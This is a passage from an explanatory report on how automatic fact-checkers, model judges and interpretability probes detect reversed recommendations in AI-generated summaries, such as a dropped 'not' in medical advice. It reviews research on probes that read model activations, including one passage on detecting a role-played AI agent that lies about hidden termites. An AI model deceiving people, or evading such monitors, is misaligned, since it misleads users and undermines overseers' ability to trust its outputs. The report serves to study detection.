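If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, the score for a summary of N sentences is (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j). In the example from Laban and colleagues, the three summary sentences have maximums of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 shows which sentence is wrong.

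The method can still approve a reversal when the advice has two parts. The table uses invented advice modelled on the NHS's, and a two-sentence report of it. The probabilities are also invented.

| Source sentence | "Free support is available." | "The service advises against vaping." |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start vaping if you do not smoke. | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| If you smoke, vaping can help you quit. | 0.02 | 0.03 |
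| Local services offer free support. | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The report scores (0.98 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.94, which is nearly perfect, but it reverses the advice for anyone who smokes. "Advises against vaping" passes because it matches the line for non-smokers, and step 3 discards the low score from the line for smokers. A strict NLI model would give less than 0.90 because the condition is missing, but a model that isn't sensitive to conditions would not.

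Averaging can also hide a reversal that the NLI model has detected. Suppose the report instead has the sentence "The service tells smokers not to quit by vaping", and its highest entailment score is 0.05. If every other sentence scores 0.98, the average is about 0.52 for a report of two sentences but 0.89 for a report of ten.

SummaC can also miss a reversal because it splits the source into sentences. If the hospital's seizure page had "do not" only in a heading above the list, SummaC would compare the snippet with each list item separately. "Put something in their mouth" would match its source line word for word and pass. Laban and colleagues also tried two-sentence blocks, which did about as well as single sentences on their benchmark, but a block of two list items would still lack the heading.

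Checkers that read the source in one piece may stop before the relevant line. The NLI detector that Faujdar and Kadvani tested read only the first 800 characters, while half of the source documents were longer than 3,458. It rated a randomly chosen false summary as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they split each document into chunks and checked every summary sentence against every chunk, as SummaC does, this rose to 68.3%, but the method needed about twenty times as many comparisons.

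### Splitting claims and counting contradictions

A sentence can contain one true claim and one false one, as Gemini's sentence about vaping did. An NLI model may give the whole sentence a middling score because half of it matches the source. Splitting the sentence into a claim about starting and a claim about quitting might give scores of 0.90 and 0.03, which would make the reversal easy to see.

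The software then has to combine the scores. Averaging 0.90 and 0.03 gives 0.47, while keeping the lowest gives 0.03. Keeping the lowest score is better for catching a single reversal, but one mistake by the NLI model is enough to make a long, faithful report fail. In the test by Faujdar and Kadvani, averaging over sentences separated true summaries from false ones better than keeping the lowest score did.

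Splitting does not help with "The service advises against vaping", which is already a single claim. To catch that error, a checker also has to test whether the report preserves each claim in the source. One measure in RAGAS, a set of tools for evaluating AI answers, uses a language model to split both the answer and a reference text into claims and check each claim against the other text. *Precision* is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports. The vaping report has a precision of 2/2, but its recall is 2/3 because it omits the line about quitting. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.80.

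Every summary leaves things out, so low recall doesn't prove a reversal. The checker also needs to distinguish a missing claim from a contradicted one, and NLI models estimate a separate probability for contradiction. Suppose the model estimates a 0.80 probability that the line about quitting contradicts "The service advises against vaping" and a 0.02 probability that the line for non-smokers does. Subtracting the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability gives 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and the checker can flag the sentence.

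The reversal passes again if the software subtracts within each pair before keeping the best result, because the line for non-smokers then scores 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. The NLI model might also label the line about quitting neutral, because a product can help people quit and still be inadvisable. A source that states its recommendation outright, as in "we recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit", would be easier to check.

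Laban and colleagues found that taking contradictions into account made little difference to the trained version of SummaC. Accuracy rose by 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points with two NLI models and fell by 0.4 points with the best one. But their benchmark mixes all kinds of factual error, and low entailment is enough to detect an invented detail, so the benefit for reversals may be larger than these results show.

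A more recent system gives contradiction as much weight as entailment. In dialogue fact-checking, a program may reword a claim before looking for evidence, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, accept the new wording only if it passes this test:

score = 0.4 × e + 0.2 × s + 0.4 × (1 − c)

In the formula, e is the lower of the two entailment probabilities (original to new version, and new version to original), c is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and s is the similarity of the two claims. Similarity has the smallest weight because it can stay high after a subtle change of meaning. Suppose a rewording drops a "not", so that s is 0.95, e is 0.05 and c is 0.90. The score is 0.25, well below the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70 that Park and Zubiaga use. The formula would be too strict for ordinary summaries, because a summary that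 leaves out details does not entail its source.

### Antonyms that checkers missed

FactCC's training examples included added negations but no antonyms, and it failed badly on antonyms. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* (2021), Chen, Liu and Qiu examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes. In one, an article reported that a Japanese court had halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, and FactCC approved the claim that the court had ordered the restart. It also approved a claim that people increasingly use outdoor space "for tending flowers", when the source said they use it for barbecues and hot tubs rather than for flowers.

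Chen and colleagues then used software to replace verbs and adjectives in summary sentences with their antonyms. All the altered sentences were supposed to be false, so a checker's accuracy is the share it caught. The table gives results for one set of news summaries. The NLI models are general-purpose models that the researchers trained themselves, and DAE is a checker that tests grammatical links between words.

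| Checker | Accuracy on the original sentences | Antonyms caught |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model (BERT) | 79.9% | 34.2% |
| NLI model (RoBERTa) | 83.3% | 17.2% |
| NLI model (ELECTRA) | 68.8% | 46.1% |
| DAE | 71.8% | 24.2% |
| FEQA | 77.9% | 29.4% |
| FactCC | 86.1% | 13.0% |
| FactCC, retrained | 88.1% | 80.5% |

The first column makes the checkers look better than they were. According to Laban and colleagues, about 85% of the original sentences were faithful, so a checker that approved everything would have scored about the same. FactCC scored barely higher.

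The retrained FactCC had learned from about 35,000 extra examples, including antonyms, and it also raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 3% of faithful sentences that software had shortened by removing phrases and clauses, compared with 25% for the original FactCC. But the same rules had produced both the extra training examples and the test sentences, so the gains may be smaller on reversals that a model writes by itself.

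Removing a phrase can make a sentence unfaithful to its source. Chen and colleagues assumed that omissions keep a sentence faithful, which is usually true for news. In a guideline, though, the missing phrase could be "aged 60 or over", and losing that condition can reverse the advice for some patients. A checker that learns to accept every omission would approve these reversals.

### False alarms on "not"

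Many NLI models learned from data in which negative words were a strong clue that one sentence contradicted the other. To build two of the main datasets, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write one that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it neither entails nor contradicts. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate something. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

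Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that words such as "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They trained a simple classifier that read only the hypothesis, without the premise it was meant to be judged against. It chose the right label for 67% of one dataset and about 53% of the other, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. The classifier also used clues other than negation, such as the tendency of neutral hypotheses to be longer.

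Faithful negative sentences were rare in the same data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 206,175 training examples in one version of MultiNLI, a widely used dataset, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) pair one of those four negative words with entailment. The data therefore contains very few cases like a guideline that says "never offer this treatment" and a summary that correctly repeats it. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples with negative words, so they may also misjudge reports such as "the committee makes no recommendation".

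A November 2025 test suggests that this problem persists in newer checkers. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of legal judgments, stories and scientific papers. One instruction was to add negations without changing the meaning, such as replacing "expensive" with "not inexpensive", so the checkers' scores should have stayed the same. The table shows the results for the legal summaries.

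| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Reworded with negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, a model that rates several qualities of a text, hardly changed after paraphrasing but fell by more than half on one kind of text when GPT-4o added negations. On the other two kinds, MiniCheck's scores fell by about 40% to 45%.

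However, many of these drops may not be false alarms, because GPT-4o sometimes reversed the meaning. In the published example, a statement that certain programs "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" became, in the supposedly equivalent version, a statement that they "do not learn" from them. Another sentence turned an unsolved problem into a solved one, so a checker should lower its score for that text.

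Mujahid and colleagues checked the edits with an NLI model, which found a contradiction with the original summary in 56% of the reworded legal sentences and in at most 3% of sentences after any other kind of edit. If those contradictions were real, a good checker's score should have fallen by about 56%, and MiniCheck's fell by 52%. But the NLI model may have flagged sentences just because they contained "not". The researchers attribute its result partly to its processing each sentence separately, and they did not have people check the edits. The test therefore shows that negation strongly affects these scores but doesn't show how often the checkers were wrong.

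False alarms can also affect what a model writes. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use entailment scores as rewards in training, or to choose between possible continuations as a model writes. The paper's own checker penalises unsupported words as they appear, and it helped a small Llama model match the faithfulness of a larger one. But if a checker wrongly gives low scores to faithful sentences containing "not", using those scores could lead a model to avoid negative wording, even when the source advises against something.

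### Question-answering metrics

QAGS and QAFactEval turn fact-checking into a comparison of answers:

1. A model writes questions about the summary.
2. A question-answering model answers each question from the source, and the metric compares this with the answer the summary gives.
3. The more the answers differ, the lower the score.

Comparing answers from the summary and the source works well for catching a wrong name. If a summary gives the wrong director of a film, the question "Who directed the film?" gets a different answer from each text. A reversed verdict can go undetected because the error may be in the question. Suppose a committee recommends night splints and a summary says that it recommends against them. A model might write the question "What does the committee recommend against?", and the answer from the summary is "night splints". Many question-answering models pick out the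 phrase in the source that fits best, which is also "night splints", so the answers match and the checker misses the reversal.

The *GO FIGURE* results fit this explanation. Wrong names and pronouns cut FEQA's score from 27.87 to 15.81, while negations and antonyms cut it only to 26.06. A yes/no question, such as "Does the committee recommend night splints?", would expose the error, as long as the answering model can reply "no". Gabriel and colleagues also found that writing the questions from the source and answering them from the summary was the more robust approach across different kinds of text.

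### Ranking a pair and flagging one summary

Some checkers can tell which of two nearly identical summaries is wrong but are much worse at judging one summary alone. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) measured both abilities with 889 minimal pairs, which people made by adding a single error to a news summary. None of the error types covers negation alone. The closest is the predicate error, in which the summary gets an action or state wrong. The table covers 116 predicate errors that people made using information from the news article.

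| Metric | Correct summary scored higher than its altered twin | Correct summary scored higher than a random altered one |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| QAFactEval | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| SummaC | 61.2% | 53.4% |
| FactCC | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| BLEU | 39.7% | 50.3% |

BARTScore is the probability that a summarisation model would write the summary, given the article. It was nearly perfect at comparing twins, because they differed only in the error. Across different articles, its scores depend heavily on length, topic and wording, and one wrong verb makes little difference. Someone who asks an assistant what NICE recommends gets one answer with no correct twin to compare it with, so the last column is the relevant measure. On that measure, even the best metric was not much better than guessing.

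Plain reversals may be easier to catch than these averages suggest. When an editor changed "urged" to "discouraged", all 12 metrics that Ma and colleagues tested gave the altered summary a lower score. When another editor changed "has signed" to "is considering signing" in a summary about a footballer's contract, only eight did. That edit, like a change from "recommends" to "is considering recommending", weakens a claim without reversing it. But both examples compare a summary with an edited copy of itself, and one example of each kind is weak evidence.

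False alarms become a serious problem when reversals are rare. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a checker flags and the share of good ones it passes. The trained version of SummaC scored 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best question-answering metric and 62.8% for FactCC. Suppose SummaC flags 74.4% of reversals and passes 74.4% of faithful reports. In the invented audit of 400 recommendations with 10 reversals, it would catch about 7 reversals and raise about 100 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 15 flagged reports to find each reversal. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more reversals.

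### Model judges

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a report against its source or a correct answer. It can handle wording that no one planned for, and developers do not have to train a special classifier.

Gharsallah and colleagues describe FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 answers with deliberate faults in 22 categories. On average, automatic judges from 2024 overlooked the faults in more than half of the cases, though they did better when given a correct answer for comparison. Factual accuracy was only one of four abilities the benchmark tested, so the figure does not measure how often judges miss reversals.

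Gharsallah and colleagues also ran their own test, first presented in 2025. They took 100 questions with correct answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many false details. In an answer about US Independence Day, for example, they changed the date, then called the federal holiday an "unofficial event", and finally replaced British rule with Spanish rule. A good judge's scores should fall steadily as the errors increase. The table shows the correlation between the level of error and the score, where −1 is perfect.

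| Method | Language model | Correlation with error level |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 |
| Claim splitting, with NLI to check the claims | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 |
| Claim splitting (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 |

The two rows for Llama 3.3 are the fairest comparison, because the same model judges the text in one and only splits it into claims in the other. Claim splitting did better, but the test favors methods that count errors, since each level adds more false details. If a reversed recommendation is the only false claim in a report of ten, counting errors would give the report 90%, even though the reader would come away with the opposite of the advice. A judge could in principle give that error more weight, but Gharsallah and colleagues did not test this, and most of their edits changed details rather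 than the direction of a claim.

Judges do have a clear advantage in that padding inflates their scores less. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, raised the scores of most checkers by adding empty sentences to summaries, with phrases such as "the document discusses". A judge based on ChatGPT was the most resistant. Averaging scores across sentences would explain some of this inflation. If a report has one correct sentence scored 0.98 and one reversal scored 0.05, adding three more sentences scored 0.98 raises its average from 0.52 to 0.79. Some checkers' scores also changed more after harmless edits than after corrections of real errors.

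A judge may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the summary. If both learned that NICE recommends graded exercise therapy, the judge may approve a summary that says so, even with the 2021 guideline in its prompt. A developer could check for this by adapting the earlier test with reworded advice on graded exercise therapy.

The judges in these tests are well behind the models of late 2026. GPT-5.5 often agreed with human graders in the audit of browser summaries, but that does not show how many contradictions it caught. In the Chinese stance-labelling test, which is closer to detecting a reversal, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely confused the two sides. They did far better than the older checkers did on antonyms, though the tasks are different.

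Those results suggest a simple checker. The judge labels the source's stance on one precise proposition, then labels the report's stance in a separate call without seeing the source, and software compares the two labels. If GPT-5.6 confused the two sides in 1.4% of its labels, as it did on those conversations, these mistakes would affect at most about 2.8% of comparisons, since each uses two labels. In the audit of 400 recommendations, that is up to 11 wrong comparisons, about as many as the 10 real reversals. Hardened or invented stances would be much more difficult to catch, because both models often confused a stance with neutrality.

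## Whether interpretability probes catch a reversal

Text-based checkers analyze only the finished report. A probe reads the model's activations, so it might find a reversal that the wording doesn't reveal. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a sentence contains a negation, whether the model takes it to be true, and whether it matches a supplied document. Only the last kind would detect a reversal directly, and no published study seems to have tested such a probe on recommendations reversed by a single word.

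### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list. In Llama 3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on hundreds of statements labelled true or false. They save the list from one layer at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence, and then fit one weight per number to separate the two groups. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average list and then compute

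probability of "true" = σ(w · h)

Here h is the statement's list, w is the list of weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose a model had only two numbers per word and training produced the weights 2 and −1. A statement with the values 1.5 and 0.5 would score (2 × 1.5) − (1 × 0.5) = 2.5, which σ converts to 0.92. The weights define a *direction* in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it.

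Such a simple classifier can't distinguish true statements from false ones on its own. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing Llama 3.1-8B's weights with random ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It was 1.0 for the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing, for the randomised one, so the probe was detecting something the model had learned.

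It is harder to establish what a probe has detected. Suppose the source is NICE's 2021 instruction not to offer graded exercise therapy, but the model learned in training that NICE recommends it. The three properties then no longer coincide.

| Report | Contains "not"? | Fits the model's belief? | Matches the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE says not to offer the therapy. | Yes | No | Yes |
| NICE says to withhold the therapy. | No | No | Yes |
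| NICE says to offer the therapy. | No | Yes | No |
| NICE says not to withhold the therapy. | Yes | Yes | No |

The presence of "not" doesn't show whether a report matches the source, and judging by the model's belief gives the wrong answer every time. Comparing the report's polarity with the source's doesn't help either. If the source recommends "not to offer", the comparison would catch the reversal "offer", but it would also flag the faithful "withhold" and miss the reversal "not to withhold".

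### A direction for "not"

The evidence that models represent negation is strong. In October 2026, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six open models as they translated short sentences. For each source language they used 150 pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference in activations:

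d = (1/N) × Σᵢ (h_neg,i − h_pos,i)

N is the number of pairs, and h_neg,i and h_pos,i are the activations for the negative and positive sentences in pair i. Whatever the two sentences share cancels out, so d mainly represents the negation. During translation, the researchers then replaced the source sentence's activations h with h + αd. A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one.

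A flip counted only if the translation was otherwise intact and the model had preserved the polarity without interference. The table gives the flip rates for sentences translated from English and the lowest rate among the four source languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese).

| Model | Negation added, from English | Negation removed, from English | Lowest rate, added | Lowest rate, removed |
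|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-1B | 86.9% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99.0% | 95.0% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 94.9% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 74.5% |

Random directions of the same size never added a negation and removed one at most 8% of the time. The direction from English also worked on the other languages, adding a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing one in 77% to 99%.

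A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features out of many thousands. In three of the models, changing a single feature was enough to flip translations. One feature in Gemma 3-4B responded to "not" in English, *pas* in French and *không* in Vietnamese. It also responded to some sentences without a negation, mainly at the Vietnamese word *tôi* ("I") and at a Chinese word that stood where the negation would have been. Adding or subtracting this feature flipped at least 91% of translations in each of the four languages. The Llama feature was weaker and removed only 57.1% of negations from Vietnamese.

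Without interference, the models almost never lost a negation. Every model preserved the polarity of at least 96 of 100 test sentences of each kind when translating from English, French and Vietnamese. In a separate set of 600 translations of negative Chinese sentences into English, at most five lost the negation. An automatic check for words such as "not" flagged 49 translations, but 44 of those expressed the negation with a word such as "unclear" or "unwilling".

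Nguyen and colleagues also trained ordinary probes to tell negative sentences from positive ones, and these were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. A model that reverses a short, plain instruction has therefore probably encoded the "not", but it didn't necessarily use it to produce its answer. The probes were accurate in many more layers than those where adding d changed the translation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) also makes the point that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

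The sentences in this study were also much simpler than a guideline. Each source sentence had one explicit negation, and none used words such as "lack" or prefixes such as "un-". Subtracting d reversed 30 of the 44 translations that used words such as "unclear", but their Chinese originals still contained an ordinary "not", so the result doesn't show that the direction covers "withhold".

A polarity probe would also be unreliable for detecting Gemini's vaping error, because it could correctly find the "should not" meant for non-smokers without showing that the model had applied it to smokers too.

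### A direction for truth

Truth probes first failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), rebuilt an earlier team's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and trained them on LLaMA 30b. Depending on the layer, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of simple scientific statements as true or false. On negated statements of this kind, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing.

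Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the positive versions of the test statements, raised accuracy to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that merely coincided with truth in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more exact explanation. They model the activations for a statement as

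a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and it points the opposite way when they are negated.

Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not require it to separate the two directions, t_G and t_P. Suppose t_G contributes 1 point to the probe's score and t_P contributes 2, and a positive score means "true".

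| Statement | From t_G | From t_P | Probe's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +2 | +3 | True (correct) |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | −2 | −3 | False (correct) |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −2 | −1 | False (wrong) |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +2 | +1 | True (wrong) |

The t_G column alone would be enough to classify all four correctly. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe to find t_G using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and it was right 93.9% of the time on topics outside its training data. An ordinary linear probe with the same balanced training was right 94.5% of the time, so for simple statements the balanced examples may matter more than the method of finding t_G.

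Two later papers attribute the original failure to different causes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1-8B and on all six with Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, so a probe could succeed while still making many mistakes.

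Poulis and colleagues instead point to the layer. In Llama 3.1-8B, they measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G had the larger share. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers they worked on both kinds. In the example, t_P's contribution had by then shrunk from 2 to perhaps 0.5, so "Paris is not in Spain" scored +0.5.

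The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the end of a 60-layer model. A weak model or an unsuitable probe more likely caused that failure. But both replies suggest that negation alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss truth probes on capable models, provided the probes are trained on data that includes negated statements and applied to a late enough layer.

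Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later, and probes transferred less well, when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. An official recommendation with an age limit and an exception may cause the same problems.

A "no recommendation" may not fit on a probe's true-false scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" doesn't necessarily mean "false". The position of an error also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens reported in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. A probe that reads only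 the last full stop of a ten-sentence summary could miss a reversal in the second sentence.

### When the model believes the reversal

A more serious weakness is that a truth probe reads the activations of the same model that wrote the answer, which would be a problem even if the probe handled negation perfectly. Suppose a model's old belief about graded exercise therapy overrides the 2021 guideline. If that belief was strong enough to determine the answer, it may well be strong enough to make the probe score the reversed recommendation as true and a faithful report as false.

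On Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) followed a probe's reading through conversations in which the user replied to the model's first answer. The reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Outdated advice can be coherent, likely and widely accepted, so a probe might read it as true.

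On the other hand, truth probes do respond to supplied text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that adding a sentence that supports or contradicts a claim changes the probe's output for that claim, though sentences that should make no difference often change it too. Bürger and colleagues' probe correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and honest replies from role-playing scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an estate agent whose instructions mention hidden termites, and it tells a buyer that there is no bug problem.

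The agent's lie and a reversed recommendation both contradict a supplied text. The lie should be easier for a probe to detect, because the model had no earlier belief about the house and had a motive to say something it could recognise as false. Neither condition holds when a model reverses a guideline because it relies on its training instead.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied what happens when a document conflicts with a model's beliefs. For each statement, they took the model's activations just before it gave a true answer and subtracted those just before it gave a false one. They did this with and without a document and measured the angle between the two resulting directions. An angle of zero would mean the document left the direction unchanged, and 90 degrees would mean the two directions had nothing in common.

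In all four models, the angle started near 90 degrees, fell sharply by the middle layers and never reached zero. It was consistently larger when the document contradicted the model's beliefs than when it agreed with them, and in three models the conflict made the angle grow again in the later layers. A probe trained on isolated facts could therefore be least reliable when prior belief is most likely to cause a reversal.

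Better training data could help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if two properties always go together in the training examples, a probe may learn either one, and tests on similar examples won't reveal which. Adding examples in which the properties differed let a probe recover the truth with an AUROC of 1.0 in the main experiment. To train a probe for reported recommendations, developers would need many documents that contradict what the model believes, with labels based on the document.

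### Probes for agreement with a document

Some detectors measure how much a model uses the source. Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks at the attention heads that carry information between words. For each head, it computes

lookback ratio = attention to the source / (attention to the source + attention to the model's own new text)

If the average attention is 0.03 to words in the source and 0.01 to words the model has already written, the ratio of the first to their sum is 0.75. A linear classifier then learns which patterns of ratios go with unsupported text.

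ReDeEP (2025) compares how much the model uses the source with how much it relies on what it learned in training. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) estimates both with less computation, using a method called DarkLens that needs no trained probe. DarkLens derives the estimates from parts of the activations that have little direct effect on the choice of the next word.

This approach is promising for the reversals that truth probes are likely to miss. A model that ignores NICE's guideline in favour of its training should show low use of the source and high reliance on memory. But a model that misreads "do not withhold" may use the source heavily and still reverse the recommendation. The lookback ratio measures attention to the source, so a high ratio doesn't show that the model understood it.

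In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect whether a sentence agrees with its source. A separate model, the *observer*, reads the source followed by the sentence, and the probe uses the observer's activations at the final full stop. On two datasets of news summaries, the probe had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. However, the unfaithful sentences each contained a detail that GPT-4.1 had made up, and made-up details may be much easier to detect than a reversal.

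Their second test, which is more relevant, uses 2,000 short stories. Each story establishes a fact early on, for example that a man is bald, and some end by contradicting it, for example with the man going for a haircut. The table gives F1 scores for detecting the contradictions. The first row is the score a detector would get by flagging every ending if half of the endings were contradictions.

| Detector | F1 on contradictory endings |
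|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.66 |
| New names in the ending | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.48 |
| Linear probe on Gemma 2-9B | 0.75 |
| The same, after more training of the observer on consistent stories | 0.89 |

The probe did best, but its score of 0.75 is only a little above the score for flagging everything. If its precision and recall were both 0.75, it would catch three-quarters of the contradictions and wrongly flag a quarter of the consistent endings. In the hypothetical audit of 400 recommendations with 10 reversals, it would give 7 or 8 correct warnings and about 98 false alarms, much like the best version of SummaC. If both were 0.89, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 43 false alarms.

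Probes may be particularly weak on copied text. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe over a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it rated least like hallucinations consistently contained repetition. Pushing a small Gemma model's activations away from the hallucination direction also made 84% of its summaries repetitive. The direction therefore seems to partly represent repetition. Google's seizure snippet repeated the hospital's list almost word for word but left out "do not", so a probe like this could have rated it as faithful.

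Bao, Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing truth probes on reversed polarity. They used yes/no questions about a supplied passage and created wrong answers by swapping "yes" and "no". Probes trained only on simple facts also worked on these answers. But the passages come from Wikipedia, so the right answer usually fits both the passage and what the model already knows. The probes could have succeeded by tracking either one.

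Researchers could easily build a direct test by pairing each of the four reports about graded exercise therapy with two invented guidelines, one that says "offer the therapy" and one that says "do not offer the therapy". Each report would be faithful to one guideline and reverse the other. A probe that responded only to "not", responded only to the model's belief, or compared the polarity of the two texts would be right in exactly four of the eight cases. Only a probe that tracked whether the report and guideline agreed in meaning could consistently do better.

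### Access to weights and transfer between models

Someone who asks a public assistant about a NICE guideline can't probe the model that answers. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their models' weights, so only they can read the activations. This matters because prior belief may cause more errors in some closed models than in open ones. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with false documents, GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Keeping the original answer was often right in that experiment, but the same tendency could lead a model to reverse a correct guideline's recommendation.

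An observer model needs only the source and the report, so it can be used without access to the original model's activations. But the observer's activations show how it processed the text, not why the original model wrote the report. Like a model judge, the observer is an external checker and could have the same outdated information about a treatment as the original model. It also has to process the whole source, which is slow for a long guideline.

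A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could probe the model directly. It would have to train a new probe whenever it changed models, because the same activation values mean different things in different models. O'Neill and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 models of several sizes, but trained a separate probe for each.

A probe may also fail on the same model if the task changes. O'Neill and colleagues' probe lost little accuracy when they trained it on one set of news summaries and tested it on another. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work by Orgad and colleagues in which truth probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on quite different ones. So a probe that finds invented details in news might need retraining on labelled reversals before a hospital relied on it for clinical guidelines.
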